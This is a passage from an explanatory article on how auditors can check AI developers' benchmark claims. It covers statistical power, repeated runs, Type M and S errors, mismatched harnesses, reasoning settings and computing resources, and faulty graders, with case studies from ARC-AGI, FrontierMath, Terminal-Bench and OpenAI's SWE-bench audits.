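The 54% ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that run-to-run variation makes up 80% of the variance. For the two related models that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, question sampling made up only about 3% of the variance. With that split, ten runs each would give about 75% power for the broader claim. Repeated runs may therefore help more when comparing two versions of one model than when comparing models from different developers, which are more likely to be good at different tasks.

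Rerunning both models can give more power than rerunning only the new one and reusing a single old run of its predecessor. For the broader claim, five runs of each model would give 34% power, while ten runs of the new model and one of the old would give about 21%, despite using one more run in total.

### How much repeated running can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the most that repeated runs could narrow the confidence interval around a single model's score. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and ran each model five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most between runs. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left few problems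 where repeats could help.

These ceilings are much lower than the one in the worked case, where unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the gain by 55%. Pairing removes much of the question-sampling variation in a single score, so run-to-run variation makes up more of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3 and problems that the models answered in one step, and agents may vary more from run to run. Their 14% is therefore weak evidence against repeating runs in a paired comparison of agents.

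They also identify a mistake that makes repeated runs look more valuable than they are, which is treating several answers to one problem as independent evidence of a model's ability. Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 answers, but putting all 495 into the simple standard-error formula gives the wrong interval. This pooled interval was about half as wide as the correct one for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as the correct one for performance on the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

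### What the runs cost

Agent benchmarks make repeats expensive because an agent may call the model dozens of times in one attempt, each time sending it a longer record of the work so far. The number of attempts is a rough guide to the cost of a check. These three plans would each give about 80% power or slightly more in the worked case:

| Claim | Tasks | Runs of each model | Attempts in total |
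|---|---|---|---|
| Better on these 500 tasks | 500 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Better on tasks of this kind | 4,600 | 1 | 9,200 |
| Better on tasks of this kind | 1,280 | 10 | 25,600 |

The benchmark has only 500 tasks, so checking the broader claim would take 4,100 new tasks under the 4,600-task plan and 780 under the 1,280-task plan. Someone would have to write each new task, build a working environment for it and make sure that the grader accepts correct solutions. At one dollar per attempt, the 4,600-task plan would cost $9,200 to run, against $25,600 for the 1,280-task plan, but the work of creating the extra tasks could outweigh that saving.

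Zhou and colleagues give a formula for balancing these costs. If $c_p$ is the cost of a new problem and $c_g$ the cost of running it once, the best number of runs is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{run-to-run variance}}{\text{question-sampling variance}} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

In the worked case, the ratio of the variances is 4, so the best number of runs is twice the square root of the cost ratio, where $c_g$ is the cost of one attempt by each model. Two runs of each model are best if a new task costs as much as that pair of attempts, and ten are best if it costs 25 times as much.

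For the single-model scores that Zhou and colleagues studied, a second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The auditor does not need to know these costs exactly. If five runs seem best but problems cost ten times as much as assumed, the interval is only 1.3% wider than it could have been, and if they cost a tenth as much, it is 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues regard the formula as illustrative because real costs vary from problem to problem.

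They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, which is enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. In the worked case, a pilot with two runs of each model would take 2,000 attempts. If it showed that most of the variance came from question sampling, the auditor could use the rest of the budget for new tasks.

### Why some extra questions add little

Each extra question helps less than the one before, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Adding 500 questions to a set of 500 reduces it by 29%, but adding 500 to a set of 4,000 reduces it by only 6%. New questions help even less if many of them share a source, such as one passage in a reading test.

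Qiu (2026) measured this loss in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One of his tests used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on 100 problems made up of ten variants from each of ten templates.

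The usual planning tool is the design effect, the factor by which grouping questions by source multiplies the variance. For $m$ questions per source, it is $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how similar results from the same source are. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software repositories, $\rho$ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

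An auditor can estimate this loss before running anything. Qiu used published results from ten earlier systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories would increase the spread of scores. For plans with two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems, though individual systems varied more. These results are for single scores, so the loss of precision for a gain could differ.

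Drawing repositories at random, regardless of size, also lowered the average score to 3 to 4 points below that of the full benchmark. An auditor who tested the new model on such a subset and compared the result with the published 64% could mistake the drop for a failure to reproduce the score.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) also found that adding questions to an already large set can bring little benefit. The paper compared how widely a benchmark spreads out different models' scores with how much one model's score fluctuates between versions saved late in training. By this measure, all the benchmarks examined improved as they grew to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. The largest, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, levelled off at about 2,000. Its scores fluctuated more than those on a 300-question sample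 from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

Fluctuations caused by small changes in training are different from the variation between reruns of a finished model. They can affect answers to many questions at once, so adding questions does not average them out. They don't matter if the claim concerns one released version of a model. But if a developer claims that a new training method produces better models, the auditor would need results from several training runs, however large the benchmark is.

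### Why underpowered checks exaggerate

With one run of each model in the worked case, the standard error is 2.2 points, so only a measured gain above about 4.2 points is significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every gain the auditor confirms will be more than twice the true one, and the average will be about 5.4 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this an error of magnitude, or Type M error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect. The ratio is about 2.7 in the worked case and would be 1.12 at 80% power. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%.

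An error of sign, or Type S error, is a significant result in the wrong direction. Here, it would mean finding the new model significantly worse when it is better. With a true gain of 2 points, about 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign. If the true gain were half a point, the check would reach significance less than 6% of the time. Those significant results would exaggerate the size of the difference tenfold on average, and about a quarter of them would have the wrong sign.

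Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared to be 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The result was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from such a survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

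They therefore advise researchers to plan a study around an effect size from outside evidence. A striking early result is a bad guide because its size may be due to luck. Similarly, if a developer ran several benchmarks and publicised the one with the largest gain, the true gain is probably smaller than the announced one. An auditor who plans for a gain of 2 points when the true gain is 1 will have much less power than expected. To detect a 1-point gain with 80% power and one run of each model, the check would need about 18,300 tasks.

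Statisticians disagree about how useful these two error measures are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not usually use them himself because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because the original paper forcefully recommends the calculations. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, criticises the measures more directly. It argues that they don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and that testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum is better.

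Whether or not an audit adopts these measures, any rule that confirms only large measured gains will exaggerate small true ones. An auditor who measures a gain of 5.4 points in the worked case should report the whole interval, from about 1 to 10 points, and should not present 5.4 as a better estimate than the developer's.

### How common the problem was

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered comparisons were common in research on language models. For each accuracy test in GLUE, then a widely used collection of language tests, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that a researcher could detect with 80% power. They compared this with the average gain in papers that claimed an improvement.

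| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gain | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest tests, the typical reported gain was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power. This figure is a prediction because most of the papers did not report significance tests, and the team had to use data from other models to estimate how often each pair of models would agree.

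The table also shows that power depends on more than the number of questions. SST-2 has fewer than four times as many questions as the benchmark in the worked case, but its smallest detectable gain is about a sixth as large. The best model on SST-2 scored 97%, and two models at that level give the same result on nearly every question, whereas coding agents that solve about 63% of tasks disagree much more often.

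Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The auditor assumes a true gain and a rate of agreement between the models, generates thousands of simulated sets of results, and applies the planned test to each. The power is the share of sets that give a significant result in the right direction. This takes minutes on a laptop and works even where Miller's formula doesn't.

### Small benchmarks

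Miller's formula treats the measured gain as normally distributed (a bell curve). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this when there are many independent questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the CLT on small benchmarks in a position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*.

One simulation study generated tests of between 3 and 100 questions for models whose true ability was set in advance, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests the rate was lower still. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also contained the true value too rarely.

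The simple formula fails most obviously when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies there is no uncertainty about the model's true success rate. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Both put the lower limit for 20 out of 20 at about 84%.

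For comparing two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, including a paired version that accounts for how often the models succeed on the same questions. In their simulations of small tests, the paired intervals contained the true value close to the stated 95% of the time, while the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals did not. Bayesian methods need a starting assumption about the models' abilities, which critics often consider arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues answer that their assumption favours no particular result, and that their intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation ones even when the assumption was wrong.

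A paired comparison on 100 questions can still have too little data, because only the questions on which the models disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the new model alone solves five questions, the old model alone solves none, and they agree on the other 95. The normal approximation gives a gain of 5 points with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.3, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

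The choice of interval method makes little difference in the worked case. For the new model's 320 out of 500, the normal interval runs from 59.8% to 68.2% and the Wilson interval from 59.7% to 68.1%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually good enough when their assumptions hold, but they deliberately don't say how many questions that takes. They still recommend their alternatives because these are easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks. Many of the specialised benchmarks they discuss have only tens of questions, such as a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. On a benchmark that small, an auditor who uses a better interval will get a more accurate error bar but will still have little chance of confirming a 2-point gain.

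## Matching the developer's test conditions

More questions and runs make a check more precise, but only for the conditions the auditor tested. Suppose that in the worked case the developer allowed two hours per attempt and the auditor allows 30 minutes. If the new model needs the extra time on some tasks, its score will tend to be too low however often the auditor repeats the test. Averaging 100 runs would then give a very precise estimate of the gain under a 30-minute limit, but the developer's claim was about the gain under a two-hour limit.

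### Random error and systematic differences

If $g$ is the true gain under the developer's conditions, the auditor measures

$$\text{measured gain} = g + b + e$$

The random error $e$ includes run-to-run variation and shrinks as the auditor averages more runs. The systematic difference $b$ comes from differences between the two set-ups and stays the same in every run. If $g$ is 2 points and $b$ is −1, the auditor's average will approach 1 point.

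A change in test conditions that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the gain. If a shorter time limit lowers each model's score by 3 points, from 64% and 62% to 61% and 59%, the gain is still 2 points. The gain changes only when a condition affects one model more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much interactions between models and harnesses disturb rankings on public agent benchmarks. Its reliability measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between the ranked systems. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, depending on the benchmark, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models regardless of harness. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model-only figures by at most 0.097,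 because most of the remaining uncertainty came from testing so few harnesses. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates of harness effects are rough too. Still, a claim about a model in a named harness is clearly much easier to verify than one about the model alone.

### The conditions that have to match

The auditor needs the same model version that the developer tested, which may not be the one on sale. ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds puzzle benchmarks, gives an example in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 76% at the lower of two computing budgets. The o3 that OpenAI released four months later scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview.

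Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. After launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI raised the published score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company then considered reverting the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The setting an auditor chooses can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that one provider, reached through an intermediary service, did not receive the correct effort setting for gpt-oss 120B, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

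Changing the harness can change a score by almost five times the gain in the worked case. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own product. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, contrast this 9.5-point difference with the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in the standard harness. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Part of the contrast is due to selection, since models chosen for leading a benchmark will have similar scores. Zhang and colleagues also report that adding a single search tool to an otherwise identical set-up raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points.

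The auditor also needs the exact version of the harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids commercial harnesses because companies change them between releases, and nobody can then reproduce the old scores.

On a small test, a difference between two harnesses may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved one model's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning another configuration unchanged also moved its result by 2 tasks. An auditor needs repeated runs with both harnesses before calling a difference systematic.

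Limits on time and text can lower a new model's score without affecting an older one's. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the token limit on its mathematics benchmark tenfold in November 2025 because models were exceeding the old limit more and more often. Epoch AI then reran a selection of recent, high-performing models.

Memory can mean the computer's working memory or the parts of a conversation that the harness keeps, and both can change scores considerably, as the experiments below show. The interface is how the harness sends requests to the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface, and the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Both companies were measuring the benefit of their own products.

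Finally, both parties must run the same questions. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the other 63 as failures would give about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too few answers came back, and warned that the 82% probably overstated the model's ability, since the missing tasks tended to be harder. The benchmark version must also match, since maintainers correct faulty tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

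### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

Coding agents write and run programs during a test, so the computer they work on can affect their scores. The AI developer Anthropic noticed this when its results on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the discrepancy to how its system enforced limits on computing resources.

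Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. The software that runs a task has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes. In Anthropic's runs, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

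Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. It kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit.

Scores did not change significantly as resources rose to three times the recommended amount (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Altogether, the unlimited setting scored 6 points higher than the strictest one (p < 0.01).

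The extra resources had begun to help agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit can therefore change the measured gain of one model over another, as well as each model's score.

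The experiment found no significant change in score up to three times the resources, but it cannot rule out an effect as large as the gain in the worked case. Anthropic's figures imply that the score rose by about 2 points over this range. With a p-value of 0.40, the standard error would be about 2.4 points and the 95% interval roughly −3 to +7 points. The experiment does support the threefold setting as a way to prevent crashes.

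Anthropic repeated the test on other Claude models and found that the effect went in the same direction but varied in size. It had not rigorously tested models from other companies. On SWE-bench, it varied memory up to five times the baseline across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with the most memory than with the least. Anthropic expected a smaller effect there because the tasks need fewer resources, and it gives no significance test for the figure. If the effect is real, a developer who tested an old model with the least memory and a new one with the most could get about three-quarters of a 2-point gain from the extra memory.

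As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched. The threshold is based on a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, plus the 1 to 2 points in an ordinary confidence interval. A larger gap may also come from resource settings, since scores at the extreme settings differed by 6 points.

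Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although it did not measure this formally. A developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which Anthropic says external evaluators can't easily do. Anthropic recommends running tests at several times and on several days. This turns some of the systematic difference into random error that averaging can reduce, but it cannot remove a delay that affects the external evaluator every day.

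### How Terminal-Bench responded

Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also ran the calibration experiments, so the new settings do not independently confirm his earlier results.

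Some limits still affect models unequally. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the time and output length limits. The maintainers say that a setting for longer outputs, which they had not turned on, might have helped.

Terminal-Bench also changed its version numbering to show which old results remain usable. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun the models, because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means they can regrade the existing answers, and a change in the third means they can reuse the old scores. In the worked case, if the 62% came from version 1.0 of a benchmark and the 64% from version 2.0, the auditor would have to rerun the old model before calculating any gain.

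### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The following April, Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's score was based on 180 problems and Epoch AI's on 290, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

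Several conditions had changed at once. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation, or that the different problem sets may explain the gap. The problem sets probably cannot explain all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5% on the larger set.

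OpenAI disclosed that its conditions were unusual. Its chief research officer said at the time that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Glazer, of Epoch AI, pointed out that the announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score roughly agrees with Epoch AI's result. Glazer did not know what produced the higher one, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Nobody outside OpenAI had enough information to vary the conditions separately, so the two tests cannot show how much each one contributed.

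### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A more recent case isolates the harness much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which created it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a feature called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on tasks that it does not publish:

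| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores differ by 37 points, and the higher one also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The effect of reasoning effort depended strongly on the harness, changing the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. An auditor who had tested reasoning effort only in the Provider Adapter would have concluded that it hardly mattered. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences within a column, such as 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

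In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

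François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that comparisons become less equal when each company uses its own settings, but considers this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. That seems right for claims about what customers can get from a system, though the Standard score is more useful for claims that one company's model is better than another's.

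Mixing harnesses can distort a comparison between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, a gain of 92 points. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points. Astra still led after this correction, but a 2-point lead could easily have disappeared or reversed.

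### Where outside scores agreed

Large discrepancies attract attention, so they give a poor idea of how often developers' scores are wrong. Epoch AI checked more systematically using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It tested one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the scores the developers had reported.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
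|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 points |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 points |

No difference was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation appears to be rare. The table contains only seven self-reported scores because Mistral had not published its own, so its score came from a third party.

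This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weak evidence against small ones. With these standard errors, a reported score had to be 4 to 6 points away from Epoch AI's to differ significantly. If a developer had inflated its score by 2 points, the test would have detected it only 10% to 17% of the time. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven together averaged 1.1 points higher. If reported scores were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the pattern is too weak to show inflation. But a similar pattern could arise if developers commonly published the better of two runs.

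An error bar that covered only run-to-run variation would have made the comparison more precise. Epoch AI usually averages many runs of a benchmark like this, so a standard error of 2 to 3 points probably comes mostly from question sampling. But if both parties used the same 198 questions, only run-to-run variation and differences in conditions can explain a gap between their scores.

The agreement may also depend on the type of test. GPQA Diamond needs little more than a prompt, a question and four possible answers. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with a gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not significant. Agreement on such a simple test is weak evidence that scores will also agree on tests of coding agents, which involve tools and time limits.

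### Resolving a mismatch

An auditor whose result differs from the developer's should first try to reproduce the old model's score, which is already known. Epoch AI describes repeated attempts to reproduce known scores as a normal part of setting up an evaluation. Before Epoch AI trusted an outside provider to run DeepSeek-V3.2 on its private mathematics problems, it confirmed that the model did equally well on public benchmarks through that provider and through the developer's own service. Anthropic also discovered its resource problem by comparing its scores with a known result.

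In the worked case, the auditor would run the old model eight times and compare the average with the published 62%. If run-to-run variation makes up 80% of the variance in the gain, as assumed earlier, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly all of it from the developer's single run. The auditor's average would have to be at least 2.8 points away from 62% to reveal a fault in the set-up. If the developer supplied eight runs, a difference of 1.3 points would be enough.

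If the old score does not reproduce, the auditor should check the logs for missing tasks, timeouts, empty answers and crashes before doing more runs. The auditor should then change one condition at a time, still using only the old model. Eight runs in each setting give 80% power to detect a change of 1.9 points, and each new setting requires another 4,000 attempts. If the auditor tests eight conditions at the usual 5% level, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will appear to matter when none does, so any significant result should be repeated.

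Once the old model's score matches the developer's, the auditor should freeze the set-up before running the new model. An auditor who keeps adjusting conditions until the new model reaches 64% is fitting the test to the claim. Some conditions may still be wrong even if the old score matches, because two errors may cancel out or a limit may affect only the new model. The auditor therefore has to compare timeouts and crashes for both models.

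Changing one condition at a time can also miss interactions like the one in the ARC-AGI-3 results. Zhang and colleagues recommend either fixing one harness for all models or testing every model in every harness. In the worked case, testing two models in two harnesses, with eight runs of each combination, would take 16,000 attempts. The auditor could then compare the gain in the developer's harness with the gain in a neutral one. But the difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 1 point, so even this experiment could not measure $b$ precisely.

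The auditor should report whatever difference remains as a separate uncertainty. Suppose the developer cannot share its harness, and the auditor judges from tests of similar harnesses that the mismatch could move the gain by up to 1 point either way. A common convention in measurement science is to treat every value in that range as equally likely and divide the half-width by $\sqrt{3}$, which gives a standard uncertainty $u_b$ of 0.58 points. If it is independent of the random error, the two combine as

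$$u_{total} = \sqrt{SE^2 + u_b^2}$$

For the claim that the new model is better on these 500 tasks, eight runs of each model give a standard error of 0.68 points. Uncertainty about the undisclosed harness raises the total to 0.89 points. If the auditor measures a gain of 2 points, the 95% interval widens from 0.7–3.3 to 0.2–3.8. With 100 runs of each model, the standard error would fall to 0.19 points, but the total would fall only to 0.61. If the auditor reports the two sources of uncertainty separately, the developer can see that disclosing the harness would now improve the check more than paying for further runs.

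## Errors in answer keys, graders and logs

A rerun repeats any mistakes in the answer key or the grader, even if the test conditions match perfectly. In the worked case, only ten tasks separate the two models, so a few marking errors can create or hide the gain.

### How marking errors change a gain

Suppose a grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and rejects a share $c$ of wrong ones. A model that truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks also gets credit for the wrong answers that slip through, so

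$$\text{measured score} = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $c$ are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\text{measured gain} = (s + c - 1) \times \text{true gain}$$

When $s$ and $c$ are both 90%, the factor is 0.8, so true scores of 64% and 62% become 61.2% and 59.6%, and the gain shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. If $s$ and $c$ add up to 100%, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and more runs cannot reveal a gain.

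More runs do not recover the missing 0.4 points. If the true gain were 1.2 points, the auditor's average would settle at 0.96, just below the 1-point margin in the claim. An auditor who knows $s$ and $c$ can divide the measured gain by 0.8, but must also divide its standard error by 0.8, so the sample has to grow by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, or 1.56. With one run of each model, testing the claim that the new model is better on tasks of this kind then takes about 7,200 tasks instead of 4,600.

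This assumes that the mistakes fall on the same tasks for both models and leave the spread of the marks unchanged. If the mistakes fall on each answer independently, they also make the models' marks differ on tasks where both did equally well. The variance of the gain per task then rises from 0.233 to about 0.33, and the auditor needs about 10,000 tasks.

Errors that favour one model are worse because they can create a gain where none exists. Suppose both models truly solve 63% of the tasks, but the grader accepts an extra 2% of the new model's wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 37% of the total, so the new model scores about 0.7 points higher, or four tasks out of 500. If the grader also rejects an extra 3% of the old model's right answers, the false gain grows by 1.9 points.

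A spot check would probably miss such a small bias. If the auditor checked 50 wrong answers from each model and the grader had accepted about 10% of each set, the difference between the two acceptance rates would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives the original problem report and writes a fix, and the grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. A different fix can fail those tests even if it works equally well.

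OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that were not needed to solve the problem. One test, for example, failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem report.

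The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose from those its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are therefore known to be faulty. That is a minimum, since the audit left out the other 362. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept bad code, because models would tend to pass those problems and they would not be selected. The results are therefore much better evidence about right answers that the grader rejected than about wrong ones that it accepted.

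If both models in the worked case failed all 82 faulty problems, removing those problems would increase the gain from 2 points to 2.4. But a model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, about three times the ten-task lead in the worked case. One of these problems needed a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem report did not explicitly require. The model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared in around version 4.1 of the software.

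OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. This is strong evidence that they had seen those tasks in training, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgements, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review with five software engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The other 445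 tasks did not get the deeper review, so the true share is higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

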